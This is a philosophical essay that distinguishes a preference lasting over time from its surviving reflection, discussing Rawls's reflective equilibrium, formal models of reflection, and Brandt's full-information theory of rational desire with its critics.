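# Persistence over time and stability under reflection as tests of idealized preferences

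## Two ways for a preference to be stable

Many philosophers hold that a person's good, or the right way to treat that person, depends on what they would want after learning more, hearing the arguments and thinking again. Present wants matter less on this view because they may rest on ignorance or haste. Psychologists, pollsters and the engineers who train AI systems on human judgments cannot give a respondent every relevant fact and argument, but they can ask the same question again a month later. People call a preference "stable" if it would survive reflection, but also if it is unchanged after a month, and a preference can easily be stable in only one of these ways.

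Scott Alexander, writing as Yvain on the forum LessWrong, gives an example in *Tendencies in reflective equilibrium*. Someone asks Bob for a fair punishment for a homeless man who steals $1,000, and Bob says ten years. Once Bob has forgotten the conversation, the questioner asks about a hedge fund manager who steals $1,000,000, and Bob says five. After Bob has forgotten both conversations, the questioner repeats the questions and gets the same answers. Then Bob sees his two answers side by side. He might stand by them and say that poor thieves deserve more prison than rich ones. Alexander thinks Bob will more probably admit to prejudice and from then on give the longer sentence to whoever stole more.

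Bob is fictional, but *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues, 2001) reports an experiment that put 1,035 jury-eligible residents of Travis County, Texas, in a rather similar position. Each participant read about one lawsuit and judged how heavily to punish the company at fault, then read about a second lawsuit of a different kind and compared the two. One case in each pair involved a physical injury (a child in hospital after a safety cap failed, for instance) and the other a financial loss (repainted cars that a company sold as new). Among those who answered in dollars, the median award for the injury cases averaged $1 million when people saw the injury case alone and $2.25 million when they saw it beside a financial case. Awards in the financial cases barely moved. The paper's explanation is that people judge a case against others of its own kind, such as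 a burned child against other household accidents, so they consider the difference between kinds of harm only when they compare cases of different kinds. A reader of Yvain's post guessed something similar about Bob, that a million dollars is not that much in the world of hedge funds and a thousand is a lot to a homeless man.

The experiment matches Bob's case only partly, because different people supplied the two medians and nobody answered the same question again after a delay. It is good evidence that a judgment can depend on which other cases the person is considering, but it did not test how long the isolated judgments would have lasted.

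### Persistence and robustness

*Persistence* means that a person gives the same judgment on the same question at a later time. It comes in degrees, so the natural measure is a probability for a given delay d:

persistence(d) = P(answer at time t + d is the same as the answer at time t)

A claim that a preference is stable has to state the delay, since a high figure for one week is little evidence of stability over ten years. If the answers are numbers, someone must also decide how close two of them have to be to count as the same. Yvain has the questioner wait before asking again because a man who remembers saying "ten" may simply repeat himself. The measurement is otherwise straightforward, and researchers have carried it out on, among other things, people's choices about which patient should receive a kidney. Developers of AI systems can use the later answer as a *delayed label*, which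 is a human judgment that they collect some time after the first response and use as training or evaluation data.

A judgment is *robust under reflection* if the person would still hold it after more information, argument and reconsideration, whether or not these ever occur. A *challenge* is anything that could prompt revision, such as a fact, an argument, a conflicting judgment of one's own, or a bare request to think again. A judgment is robust with respect to a set of challenges, C, if the person would still give the same answer after taking in any one of them. A graded version would measure the share of challenges in C that would leave the answer unchanged.

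The claim that a judgment is robust has no definite content until somebody specifies C. Bob's ten years may well survive a set that contains only "Are you sure?", but probably not one that includes his own verdict on the fund manager. Every judgment is robust if C is empty, and hardly any is if C contains everything that could change a mind, including brainwashing and blows to the head. Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, imagines a harder case between these extremes, a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. If an altruist learns that the novel would work on him too, whether his altruism is robust depends on whether the novel belongs in C, and he and the egoist he would become are likely to disagree about that. Two arguments that fail separately may also succeed together, and their order can matter, so a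 careful specification of C lists sequences of challenges as well as single ones.

Persistence depends on what happens as time passes, while robustness depends on what would happen under conditions that may never occur. Fragility is a familiar example of a property that, like robustness, depends on what would happen. On the traditional analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a glass vase, a fragile vase is one that would shatter or crack if someone dropped or knocked it. A vase can stand on a shelf for a century without becoming any less fragile. Bob's sentences are likewise fragile but undisturbed until someone shows him both numbers.

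Since the two properties are distinct, there are four combinations, and ordinary life supplies examples of each.

| | Lasting | Not lasting |
|---|---|---|
| **Robust** | A woman wants her doctors to tell her the truth about her health. She says so at thirty and at sixty, and the best case for kindly lies would not move her. | A man has a favourite song in March. No fact about it and no critic could talk him out of it, but by June he is tired of it. |
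| **Not robust** | A commuter has bought the same brand of painkiller for twenty years. He would switch at once if he learned that the cheaper packet beside it contains the same drug. | A shopper wants a coat because a sign says it is the last one. The wish is gone by morning, and a glance at her bank balance would have ended it in the shop. |

Bob belongs in the same cell as the commuter. The song is the example most open to dispute, because one could reply that a liking that fades by itself was never robust. That reply works only if C includes hearing the song two hundred more times. Some philosophers would include such repeated experience in C and others would leave it out, so the song's cell depends on that choice.

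### Inertia and entrenchment

A judgment can last for two kinds of bad reason. In *inertia*, it lasts because nothing has led the person to reconsider it, as with the commuter. In *entrenchment*, it survives challenges whatever their merit, because the person cannot or will not revise it. Suppose a pharmacist explains to another customer that the two packets contain the same drug, and the customer grants the point, has no reply, and goes on paying double. Unlike the commuter's preference, this customer's has been tested, and it did not change. Sunstein and colleagues describe inertia on the scale of a legal system. Officials set penalties for one category of misconduct at a time, and hardly anyone compares the categories, so gross inconsistencies can persist indefinitely.

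Repeating a question is a poor way to distinguish inertia from entrenchment. Suppose a person meets challenges to a judgment at random, at an average rate of λ a month, that each challenge overturns the judgment with probability f, and that nothing else changes it. If we ignore people who change their minds and then change back, the chance that the judgment lasts d months is e^(−λfd). Someone who rarely meets a challenge, about once in ten months, might give way half the time. Another person might meet five a month and give way to only one in a hundred. The product λf is 0.05 in both cases, so each has about a 55 percent chance of giving the same answer a year later.

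Survival under challenge is also an incomplete test, because an entrenched judgment passes whatever C contains. Telling conviction from stubbornness requires a further property, *responsiveness to reasons*, which a judgment has if it would change were the considerations bearing on it relevantly different. The woman who wants the truth from her doctors has this property if she would make an exception for news that could itself stop her heart. The stubborn customer lacks it if he would keep buying his brand even after learning that the tablets were chalk. The political philosopher John Rawls set a similar requirement for competent moral judges in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). Such a judge may come to a question with an opinion already formed but is always willing to reconsider it when offered further evidence and reasons.

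Psychologists measure something close to robustness, but without that requirement. They call it *resistance*, meaning how little an attitude changes under attack, whether or not the attack is sound. They also tend to combine it with persistence. Tormala and Rucker (2025), in *Attitudes*, call an attitude durable when it both resists persuasion and persists over time. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, a review of research on why people fail to act as they intend, separates durability into its two parts, temporal stability and pliability.

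An attitude can also have low resistance, giving way to the first argument against it, and still be robust, in that its holder would keep it after hearing all the arguments. In one of Tormala and Rucker's examples, people strongly endorse the claim that it is useful to brush one's teeth daily, yet they give way easily when a psychologist attacks it, because they have no practice in defending it. But the claim is true and the case for it is good, so they would presumably return to it if they heard more of the arguments, including a dentist's reply.

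### Three terms from philosophy

An *idealized preference* is what a person would prefer after a specified process of improvement, such as full information or long reflection. Carlsmith states the theory of value that goes with it, on which a thing is intrinsically valuable, relative to an agent, if and only if, and because, the agent would have certain favourable attitudes towards it after some idealization procedure. The "because" means that the improved person's attitudes make the thing valuable rather than detect a value that was already there. The procedure might supply all the relevant facts, or a vivid imaginative grasp of them, or remove biases and inconsistencies. In Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot, and he would stop caring in this way if he knew. Denny is inclined to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, but would give the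 money to a malaria charity if he pictured more vividly the lives it would save. Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, gives a closely related view, on which values are exactly the things that people like us would tend to value under ideal conditions. Richard Brandt's version describes the process in the most detail, and depends on which desires survive full information.

A *considered judgment* is one that a person makes with the ability, the opportunity and the desire to judge correctly. Rawls (1999) uses the term in *A Theory of Justice* to pick out the judgments that reflect people's moral capacities with the least distortion. He sets aside judgments that people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. The common excuses for error do not apply to the judgments that remain. These conditions all concern the circumstances in which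 someone judges, so Bob, calm and with no stake in either theft, could meet them on both occasions and still hold two numbers that he would reject if he considered them together. The longer list of conditions in Rawls's 1951 paper also required a kind of persistence, since competent judges had to reach the same verdict on similar cases at other times and places.

*Reflective equilibrium* is a state in which a person's judgments, principles and background theories fit together after mutual adjustment. Rawls describes someone who weighs various conceptions of justice, then either revises particular judgments to fit one of them or keeps the initial convictions. Bob does this on a small scale. He cares more about the principle that greater thefts deserve longer sentences than about either of his numbers, so he changes a number. If he had cared more about the numbers, he would have dropped the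 principle. In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person considers only principles that roughly match existing judgments, and smooths out irregularities. In wide reflective equilibrium, the person considers every conception to which they might plausibly conform, along with all the relevant philosophical arguments, and may end up changing their views radically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* stresses Rawls's point that even the firmest convictions are only "provisional fixed points".

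Readers from different backgrounds often misunderstand one another's use of the term. A LessWrong comment that opens "A couple of quick points about 'reflective equilibrium'" notes that philosophers usually mean a temporary coherence, which a new consideration may upset, while many on the forum meant the final state of someone who has considered every possible moral argument. The definition above follows the philosophers' usage.

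### Two other meanings of "stable"

Rawls also wrote at length about stability in a sense that has little to do with either persistence or robustness. In a passage quoted in Klosko (2015), *Stability*, he says that an equilibrium is stable when departures from it call into play forces that tend to restore it. Klosko distinguishes a stable society, in which people generally comply with the rules and something checks violations, from a stable conception of justice, which people who live under it come to comply with for its own sake. Both kinds of stability concern whether a social order can hold together, and an order might do so for centuries because of judgments that few of its members would keep after reflection.

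In the remaining sense, a goal is stable if its holder would keep it when offered the chance to remove it. Yvain first uses the word differently, saying that Bob's repeated answers confirm "stable preferences". A few paragraphs later, he imagines writing out the formula that really generates Bob's sentences, with terms for the thief's wealth, how recently Bob has eaten and whether the local sports team won the pennant. He calls this formula unstable because Bob would choose brain surgery to be rid of it. A goal can be unstable in this sense even if it would survive argument. Carlsmith's Harriet feels a sadistic desire for a co-worker to fail and suffer, and wishes that she did not. She might well accept the surgery, even if no fact or argument could make the desire go away.

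## What reflective equilibrium asks of a judgment

In *A Theory of Justice*, published twenty years after his 1951 paper, Rawls named reflective equilibrium and dropped the requirement that a judgment persist over time. He kept another requirement from the earlier paper, that a judgment hold up when the person compares it with principles.

### The conditions of 1951 and 1971

*Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* sets seven conditions on a considered judgment. Four of them have a counterpart in the book.

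| 1951 | 1971 |
|---|---|
| The judge will not suffer for deciding one way or the other. | Rawls leaves out judgments that people make when upset or frightened. |
| The judge does not stand to gain from the verdict. | The same. |
| The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one and not too hard. | No counterpart. |
| The judge has looked into the facts and heard every side. | The judge has the ability and the opportunity to decide correctly. |
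| The judge feels certain. | Rawls leaves out hesitant judgments. |
| Competent judges have decided similar cases the same way at other times and places. | No counterpart. |
| The judge has not consciously applied an ethical principle. | No counterpart. |

The sixth condition, which Rawls called stability, requires competent judges to agree with one another as well as to keep to their verdicts over time. Judgments fail it if the judges decide one way one day and the other way the next, or if a third of them say yes, a third say no and the rest cannot decide. His reason was that nobody should have much confidence in a verdict that competent people dispute, and a change of mind over time is only one form of disagreement. Repeating a verdict for forty years would not make it stable if the other judges kept reaching the opposite one.

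Agreement over time helped decide which judgments entered Rawls's inquiry, but even in 1951 a judgment that entered could still be rejected in favor of a principle. One of his tests for principles was whether a principle could "hold its own" against considered judgments that conflict with it. In his example, people often condemn others for traits of character that those others would have had regardless of their choices. When someone points out that this breaks a rule they accept, they frequently withdraw the blame and keep the rule. Rawls hoped that in such cases one could also find the cause of the mistake, such as a false belief or a narrow bias.

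There is a good argument against screening judgments in advance at all, which Knight makes about the requirement of confidence in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*. Suppose two principles, P and Q, each imply a verdict on the same ten cases. Someone hesitantly accepts all ten of P's verdicts and accepts just one of Q's, with complete confidence. If only confident judgments count, Q has one judgment in its favor and P has none. Knight allows that the one firm conviction might outweigh the ten weak ones, but thinks the person should find this out by reflecting, not have it settled beforehand by a rule. The same argument works against a requirement of persistence. Suppose a man occasionally feels that eating meat is wrong, but on most days does not. His occasional judgment would fail any repeated survey, but it could still be the one he would keep after thinking the matter through.

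### No judgment is fixed for good

The book's examples of firm convictions are that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. Rawls thinks people have examined these questions carefully and reached what they believe is an impartial verdict, so any conception of justice has to fit it. They are much less sure how a society should distribute wealth and authority, and may look to a theory for guidance on that question. But even the firm convictions are "liable to revision", and the equilibrium itself is just as provisional, because a closer look at the theory's starting conditions or a single awkward case can upset it.

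The method therefore relies on robustness and doesn't require a judgment to last for any length of time. Rawls came close to the definition of robustness in 1975, when he described the aim as a view that "would survive the rational consideration of all feasible conceptions" and of all reasonable arguments for them (quoted in Beisbart and Brun 2024, *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*). Beisbart and Brun think this goes too far. With so many challenges to consider, the method risks becoming the advice to adopt whichever view seems best all things considered, which is hard to dispute but also hard to use. The standard also depends heavily on what counts as "reasonable". That word presumably excludes Carlsmith's novel that turns altruists into egoists, but the exclusion needs a justification.

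Rawls doubted that anyone could get through the whole set, and a person who had done so could hardly know that no revision remained. David Lewis set a more modest goal in the introduction to his *Philosophical Papers* (1983). He holds that intuitions and theories are both just opinions, and that the common task of philosophers is to find which equilibria can withstand examination. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he adds that there is no real equilibrium if a philosopher's official theory conflicts with "what we cannot help thinking outside the philosophy room".

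Asking the same question more than once would help somewhat in applying that condition. A philosopher might doubt that other people have minds while she works through the argument at her desk, then take it for granted at dinner that they do. An interviewer who questioned her only at her desk might conclude that her doubt had survived every objection. Asking again at dinner would show that she had two views and was moving between them.

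### Resting, recovering and converging

People who speak of reflection "reaching an equilibrium" may mean any of three things. A *resting point* is a view that the person's reflection leaves unchanged as long as nothing new comes in. A resting point is *recoverable* if the person returns to it after a disturbance. A *universal endpoint* is a view that the person would reach from any starting view, whatever the order of the arguments. Every universal endpoint is recoverable, and every recoverable view is a resting point, but the reverse is not true in either case.

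A toy model makes the differences easier to see. It is purely an illustration, with a rule chosen for its simplicity, and nobody has fitted it to real people. Let x stand for someone's view of a practice, positive if they approve and negative if they disapprove. One round of reflection changes x to

x + 0.5(x − x³)

The view stays unchanged only where x − x³ is zero, so the resting points are −1, 0 and 1. A judgment at 0 will stay there unless something disturbs it. If a chance remark moves it to 0.1, reflection then takes it to 0.15, 0.22, 0.33, 0.47, 0.66, 0.85 and 0.97, and after eight rounds it is practically at 1. This could describe a person who leans slightly towards approval and therefore finds the arguments on that side a little more convincing each time.

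A judgment at 1 can recover from a disturbance, but only if x stays above zero. If it is lowered to 0.7, reflection brings it back to 0.88, then 0.98, then almost exactly 1. If it is lowered to −0.2, reflection carries it the rest of the way to −1. The slope of the rule at any x is 1.5 − 1.5x², which is the factor by which a round of reflection multiplies a very small displacement. At 1 and −1 the factor is 0, so small displacements vanish quickly. At 0 it is 1.5, so they grow by half each round, and a judgment there cannot recover at all. A monthly survey of two undisturbed people, one at 0 and one at 1, would still find both perfectly persistent.

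The model has no universal endpoint, and the order and timing of arguments can decide the outcome. Suppose one argument for the practice adds 0.3 to x, an equally strong argument against it subtracts 0.3, and the person reflects for one round after each. Someone who starts at 0 and hears the favourable argument first moves to 0.3, then to 0.44 on reflection. The opposing argument lowers x to 0.14, and further reflection takes it to 1. If the same person hears the opposing argument first, x ends at −1. Timing matters when, for example, two opposing arguments each subtract 0.6 from a view at 1. They overturn the view if one round of reflection separates them, but it recovers if there are three rounds between them.

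Rawls's equilibrium only has to be a resting point. Lewis wanted an equilibrium that withstands examination, which must at least be recoverable. The final state that many LessWrong writers had in mind is even more demanding. Anyone who speaks of *the* outcome of a person's reflection, without saying where it starts or in what order the arguments come, assumes a universal endpoint.

### Does reflection have to settle?

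There is no obvious reason why reflection must end in an equilibrium, and Daniel Bonevac titled a 2004 paper *Reflection without Equilibrium*. Someone might change a principle to fit a judgment, then a judgment to fit the new principle, and so on indefinitely. The toy model does this if 0.5 is replaced with 2, so that the person overreacts at every round. A view that starts at 0.1 then goes to 0.30, 0.84, 1.33, −0.74, −1.41 and 1.37, and never settles, even though no new argument arrives. The LessWrong comment "A couple of quick points about 'reflective equilibrium'" raises the same possibility, that a person's conclusions might wander chaotically as they reconsider old arguments. It proposes speaking of "the possibly null set of eventual reflective equilibria".

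Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, proved that this cannot happen in their own model, and the proof is short enough to follow. They represent a topic by a finite list of sentences and the logical relations between them. A person accepts, rejects or has no view on each sentence, and these are the person's commitments. The person also has a theory, which is a consistent set of principles from the same list. A formula gives every combination of commitments and theory a score:

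Z = α_A × account + α_S × systematicity + α_F × faithfulness

Account measures how closely the theory's implications match the commitments. Systematicity is high when few principles have many implications. Faithfulness measures how fully the person has kept their original commitments. It equals 1 − (k/N)², where k is the number of original commitments dropped or reversed and N is the number of sentences. The weights on these three measures add up to one.

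The person then alternates between adopting whichever theory scores highest with the present commitments and adopting whichever commitments score highest with that theory. If the present choice ties for best, the person keeps it, so every change strictly raises the score and the person can never return to an earlier position. Reflection stops when neither step changes anything. This must eventually happen because there are only finitely many positions. Seven sentences, for instance, allow 3⁷ = 2,187 sets of commitments.

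The process ends because the list of sentences, the logical relations, the weights and the record of original commitments are all fixed at the start. The theorem therefore guarantees a resting point, but it does not show that the person would return to that point after meeting a case missing from the list, which real reflection often turns up.

Whether that matters depends on the version of the method. Knight, following the philosopher Michael DePaul, contrasts a conservative version with a radical one. In the conservative version, people revise judgments only to remove incoherence, and their initial levels of commitment determine how. DePaul remarks that a machine could perhaps do the rest once the initial judgments are in place, and the computer model nearly does this. In the radical version, people may revise any judgment, however committed they were to it, and experiences count as well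 as arguments. Knight's example is a white middle-class man who watches a film about the lives of black working-class women, which might correct for something missing from his upbringing. If he ought to seek out every experience that might offset his biases, the list of sentences is never complete, so the proof does not apply to him.

### Does it settle in one place?

Even when the process ends, it need not end in the same place each time. Beisbart and colleagues work through an example with seven sentences. Sentence 1 implies sentences 3, 4 and 5 and the denial of 6. Sentence 2 implies 5, 6 and 7 and the denial of 4. The person starts by accepting sentences 3 to 7, which are consistent with one another, but no single principle explains them all. Sentences 1 and 2 would each explain three of them, but 1 and 2 contradict each other.

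In the run that the paper describes, the person first adopts 2 and 3 as principles, then gives up sentence 4, then decides that 3 is not worth keeping as a separate principle, which leaves sentence 2 as the whole theory. The person now accepts 2, 5, 6 and 7, rejects 1 and 4, and has no view on 3. But 1 and 7 would have done equally well as principles at the first step, and the program breaks such ties at random. Choosing 1 and 7 leads by a mirror-image route to accepting 1, 3, 4 and 5 and rejecting 2 and 6, so whether the person ends up accepting or rejecting sentence 4 depends on a random draw. With the paper's weights (0.35, 0.55 and 0.1), both final positions score about 0.992 out of a possible 1.

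Beisbart and colleagues also ran two sets of 500 simulations. The first varied the original commitments, and 95 percent of runs ended in a position with the highest available score. In three quarters of those, the theory implied all of the person's commitments and nothing else. The second set varied the weights instead, and the corresponding figures were 88 percent and 65 percent. The score includes faithfulness to the original commitments, so the best position can differ from person to person. Everyone in a population could therefore reach the top score and still disagree, which means these figures don't measure convergence on a single answer.

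The percentages also come from very small examples. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* reports a later, much broader set of simulations that compared four variants of the model, including the original. The results depended so heavily on the simulations' setup that they supported no general conclusion about how well the variants perform. It would therefore be unwise to treat 95 percent as an estimate of how often reflection succeeds.

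Agreement between people seems harder to reach than equilibrium within one person. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a model that guarantees every individual an equilibrium. Even with numerous constraints on how people deliberate, they found it surprisingly difficult for a community to converge on a small number of equilibria. A reply to the LessWrong comment suggests one reason to expect several equilibria in practice. Some judgments are correct only if other people share them, such as which side of the road to drive on or whether to address strangers by their first names, and some moral judgments may be of this kind.

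There is some evidence that order matters. A 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that the order and framing of cases influenced professional philosophers' judgments. Neither reflection nor expertise on the topics reduced the effect. This counts against the hope that careful thought will remove the influence of its starting point. But the study tested judgments about particular cases, and it does not establish that two people who met the same arguments in different orders would still disagree after years of reflection. The encyclopedia adds that people who know about order effects can treat that knowledge as another background theory and try to compensate.

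### Justified for the time being

Critics have taken this as an objection to the method. David Copp complained that its standard of justification drifts whenever someone changes their mind, and others have said that a method with several possible outcomes cannot settle what anyone should believe. Rawls had already accepted that a person's starting judgments, or the course of their reflection, might affect which equilibrium they reach, but he set the question aside.

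He could do so because he claimed little for the result. Someone who reaches an equilibrium has, in his words, done what they can "for the time being" to make their convictions coherent and to justify them. A doctor can be right to act on a diagnosis based on today's tests, even if a test next week overturns it. Defenders of reflective equilibrium similarly argue that a moral belief can gain support by fitting better with everything else a person has thought through, even if there are fixed moral facts and the person later moves away from them.

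T. M. Scanlon has a further reply for when two people reach different equilibria. He says each should review the judgments they started from and the revisions they made, to see why they diverged and whether, on further thought, one of them chose badly. If neither did, he is willing to call both views equally justified. He also denies that a conscientious search for equilibrium is enough to show that the person is justified in accepting the result. On this view, an equilibrium is a reason to take someone's position seriously, but others can still find fault with how they reached it.

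These are good replies if the question is what someone should believe today. They help much less with a theory that defines a person's good as what they would want at the end of reflection, much as full-information accounts define it as what the person would want after learning all the relevant facts. Such a theory needs reflection to have an end. If there are several possible ends, it also needs a rule for choosing among them, or it must count only what they have in common, which in the seven-sentence example would be only sentence 5.

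## Desires that survive full information, and why they survive

Full-information accounts narrow the problem by giving the improved person the relevant facts and a proper chance to take them in. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt wanted to replace "good" with "rationally desired", and to define a rational desire as one that would survive the facts, so that a psychologist could in principle find out what is good for someone. This tests a desire's robustness by challenging it with information. Its weakness is that a desire can survive because it is worth having or because nothing can shift it, and Brandt counts both as rational.

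### Brandt's test

Brandt starts with intrinsic desires, which are desires for things for their own sake. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that such a desire would persist even if the person stopped thinking about the thing's probable consequences. The commuter's preference for one brand of painkiller is not intrinsic, since he only wants his headache to go away. It is easy to see how facts could change a preference like his, but much less obvious that they could change someone's love of money or fear of dogs.

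The person then repeatedly calls the relevant information to mind, in an ideally vivid way and at an appropriate time. Brandt called this process cognitive psychotherapy. He ruled out appeals to prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced states of feeling such as relaxation, because he wanted facts and logic to be the only influences. A desire is rational if it would survive this process, or if the process would produce it, and irrational if it would not survive. The definition applies even if the person never undergoes the therapy.

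Reflection has to be able to weaken an intrinsic desire for any of this to work, and Brandt used the learning theory of his day to explain how it could. Adrian Piper goes through his explanation in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*. People come to like a neutral thing because it accompanies something pleasant, and the liking then spreads to similar things. Suppose a man likes a certain café because he used to meet his friends there, and has come to like every other branch of the chain. He could lose the liking in three ways:

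- In *counterconditioning*, something unpleasant takes the place of the pleasant thing. The man starts to meet his divorce lawyer at the café, and comes to dislike it.
- In *inhibition*, the pleasant thing simply stops. His friends move away, and after enough visits alone he no longer feels drawn to the place.
- In *discrimination*, he reminds himself of the differences between similar things. The branch at the railway station has the same cups and chairs, but his friends never went there.

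Discrimination matters most to Brandt because a person can do it just by thinking. He hoped it would remove several kinds of mistaken desire. Some depend on a false belief, as when a woman wants to be a stockbroker because she wrongly thinks her parents care most about her financial security. Others come from advertising or cultural prejudice instead of experience, or from an untypical example, such as a single dog bite. Still others come from early deprivation, as when a poor child grows up to crave wealth.

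Piper doubts that reflection would remove the craving for wealth. Someone who thinks back on a poor childhood may feel proud of having escaped it and want money even more. The desire would then survive, and Brandt would have to count it as rational, even though he gave it as an example of a mistake.

### The entrenchment objection

In a passage that Sennett quotes, Brandt wrote that his therapy may fail to extinguish some desires because the person learned them so firmly in childhood. He added, "By my definition these qualify as rational." The objection starts from this remark.

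1. A desire is rational if it would survive cognitive psychotherapy.
2. Some desires would survive it only because early conditioning fixed them too firmly for information to weaken.
3. So those desires are rational.
4. But firm conditioning does not make a desire rational, and these desires have nothing else in their favor.
5. So survival is not enough, and premise 1 is false.

Brandt accepts the argument as far as step 3. Sennett thinks he should have been more troubled by it. He gives the examples of a compulsive eater who fully understands the danger to himself and an alcoholic who keeps drinking after he has lost his family, job and friends. One could reply that neither man really appreciates the facts. Sennett calls this speculation at best, and he is right if the only evidence for it is that the two men have not changed. If the persistence of a desire always showed that the person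 had not appreciated the facts, no desire could survive full information.

Brandt has a better defense. By "rational" he meant only "not irrational", so he was not recommending the alcoholic's craving. The man presumably also wants his family back, and if that desire would also survive full information, he may have far more reason to stop drinking than to continue. This makes step 3 easier to accept. However, Brandt also wanted "rationally desired" to replace "good", and it is hard to see why a drink would be good for someone just because full information wouldn't remove his desire for it.

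Sennett suggests three categories. Irrational desires would change under the therapy, rational ones would appear or grow stronger, and non-rational ones would be unaffected. This is a more believable description of the alcoholic's craving. But information probably doesn't affect most people's liking for chocolate either, so a theory of the good would still have to explain why satisfying that liking benefits them if satisfying the craving does not benefit the alcoholic.

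Norman Daniels, another critic Sennett discusses, proposed keeping Brandt's approach but using more powerful techniques on clearly mistaken desires. That might well cure the alcoholic, but somebody would have to know which desires are clearly mistaken before the therapy begins, and Brandt designed the therapy to find that out.

### Surviving "for whatever reason"

Piper traces the difficulty to an ambiguity that she also finds in John Stuart Mill. Mill held that the higher of two pleasures is the one that people who have experienced both would choose. Their choice might make the pleasure higher, or their experience might enable them to recognize that it already is. Brandt's test allows the same two readings. A desire might be rational because it survives, "for whatever reason", or it might survive because the person recognizes that it is rational. Piper argues that Brandt chose the first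 reading, and that most of his troubles follow from it.

Two teachers might each think hard about the pay, the hours and the other careers open to them, and still want to teach. One has seen what her pupils gain from her lessons. The other was told from the age of four that teaching is the only decent occupation, and no fact about the job makes any difference to him. Both desires pass Brandt's test, but only hers passes on the recognition reading.

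Piper also finds a circle in Brandt's definition of relevant information, which counts a fact as relevant to a desire if and only if it would affect the desire. Brandt's wording in a 1972 paper, quoted in Shope's (1978) *Rawls, Brandt, and the Definition of Rational Desires*, has the same result, since it covers only facts that would tend to weaken or strengthen the desire. In Piper's example, someone who wants to drink themselves into oblivion reads in a medical journal about what alcohol does to the liver. If the article doesn't affect the desire, it was never relevant, and nobody can accuse the drinker of ignoring relevant information. Brandt could escape the circle by counting every fact about alcohol as relevant, but the desire would still survive all of them and would still count as rational. The circle is therefore a smaller problem than treating survival as sufficient for rationality.

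Piper says that to adopt the recognition reading, Brandt would have needed an account of what makes a desire's content rational and of the capacity by which people recognize it. He would also have had to set aside cases in which the merit of a desire, such as the desire for friendly relations with others, is obvious but some other emotion blinds the person to it. Above all, he would have had to give up hope of defining the good without relying on values. Piper thinks his account relies on values anyway, because he ranks analysis above intuition and self-scrutiny above spontaneity. She does not fault him for this, since she thinks rational discussion requires relying on values. Sennett similarly complains that Brandt excludes relaxation but keeps vividness and repetition, though the latter two are not facts or logic either.

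The choice between the readings also affects whether idealizing has a point. In a 2005 passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Against utilitarianism*, David Enoch compares idealization to looking after a watch. People keep a watch's battery charged because they want it to track the time. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, a fresh battery would not make it more accurate. Similarly, if information helps people recognize which desires have merit, there is an obvious reason to supply it, but if surviving desires are rational only because they survive, Brandt needs some other reason to prefer an informed person's desires to an ignorant person's.

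Information matters partly because it prevents mistakes about how to get what one wants, such as Alfred's mistake about the robot puppy. But Denny already knows that his $10,000 could save lives, and the therapy would only make his picture of those lives more vivid. Avoiding factual mistakes doesn't explain why the more vivid picture should have more authority.

### Why a desire must actually fade

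Brandt counted a desire as irrational only to the extent that repeated reflection would actually diminish it. He rejected a weaker standard, on which a desire is irrational if reminders of how its object differs from the original source of pleasure could conceivably weaken it. As Piper quotes him, this would condemn "A liking for Christmas carols, affection for one's mother" and nearly everything else that people have learned to like. For example, a child may first enjoy carols because they come with presents. Learning theory allows that if, as an adult, the same person kept repeating during a carol service that there will be no presents, they might eventually enjoy the music less.

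Piper replies that this is no distinction, because "would actually diminish" is still a claim about something that may never happen. Her objection is too quick, because what could happen is not always what would happen. A vase dropped onto a thick carpet could conceivably break, but many vases would not. Similarly, a love of carols that could in principle fade might, in a particular person, survive any amount of reflection. Piper's point that such claims are hard to check is stronger. If Brandt had required that a desire will in fact diminish, he would have had to wait to see whether it did, and could not have said in advance which desires are rational, as he needs to do for benevolence.

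The looser test is clearly too strict, but this doesn't show that Brandt's own test is right. Affection for one's mother passes his test because conditioning has fixed it firmly, and the alcoholic's craving passes for the same reason. If a particular son's affection did fade after he reminded himself every night for a year that he loves his mother only because she happened to be the one who fed him, Brandt would have to call the affection irrational to the extent that it had faded. It would be more natural to say that the son had spoiled something worth having by dwelling on a fact that gave him no reason to love her less. Both versions of the test measure how much reflection weakens an association, not whether reflection ought to weaken it.

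### Other ideal conditions

Three later philosophers changed what the improved person receives, and also which of that person's attitudes counts.

| | What the person receives | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt | Relevant facts, vividly and repeatedly | The desires that remain |
| Peter Railton (1986) | Full and vivid information, with no errors of reasoning | What the improved person would want the actual person to want |
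| Lewis | The fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing | What the person would want to want |
| Michael Smith (1994) | All relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and a coherent set of desires | What the improved person would want the actual person to do |

Railton's two-person arrangement avoids one awkward result of Brandt's test. A woman halfway through a detective novel wants to know who the murderer is. If she had all the facts, she would already know and the desire would be gone, so Brandt would apparently have to call it irrational. On Railton's account, her informed self can still want her uninformed self to go on reading. Shope thought that Brandt's definition, and a similar one by Rawls, failed mainly because they rely on conditionals about what would happen in other circumstances. The detective novel illustrates one way this can fail, since learning the facts removes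 the desire without showing that anything was wrong with it.

Railton and Lewis can also handle many cases of addiction. A fully informed alcoholic may crave a drink and wish he did not, so his craving survives but doesn't show that the drink would be good for him. However, conditioning can also produce desires about one's own desires. *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire* (Noggle 1995) describes Gretel, whom a psychologist conditions to want to return to his laboratory and have more desires implanted. She consents to the treatment and wants the desires it will give her, but the psychologist produced that consent.

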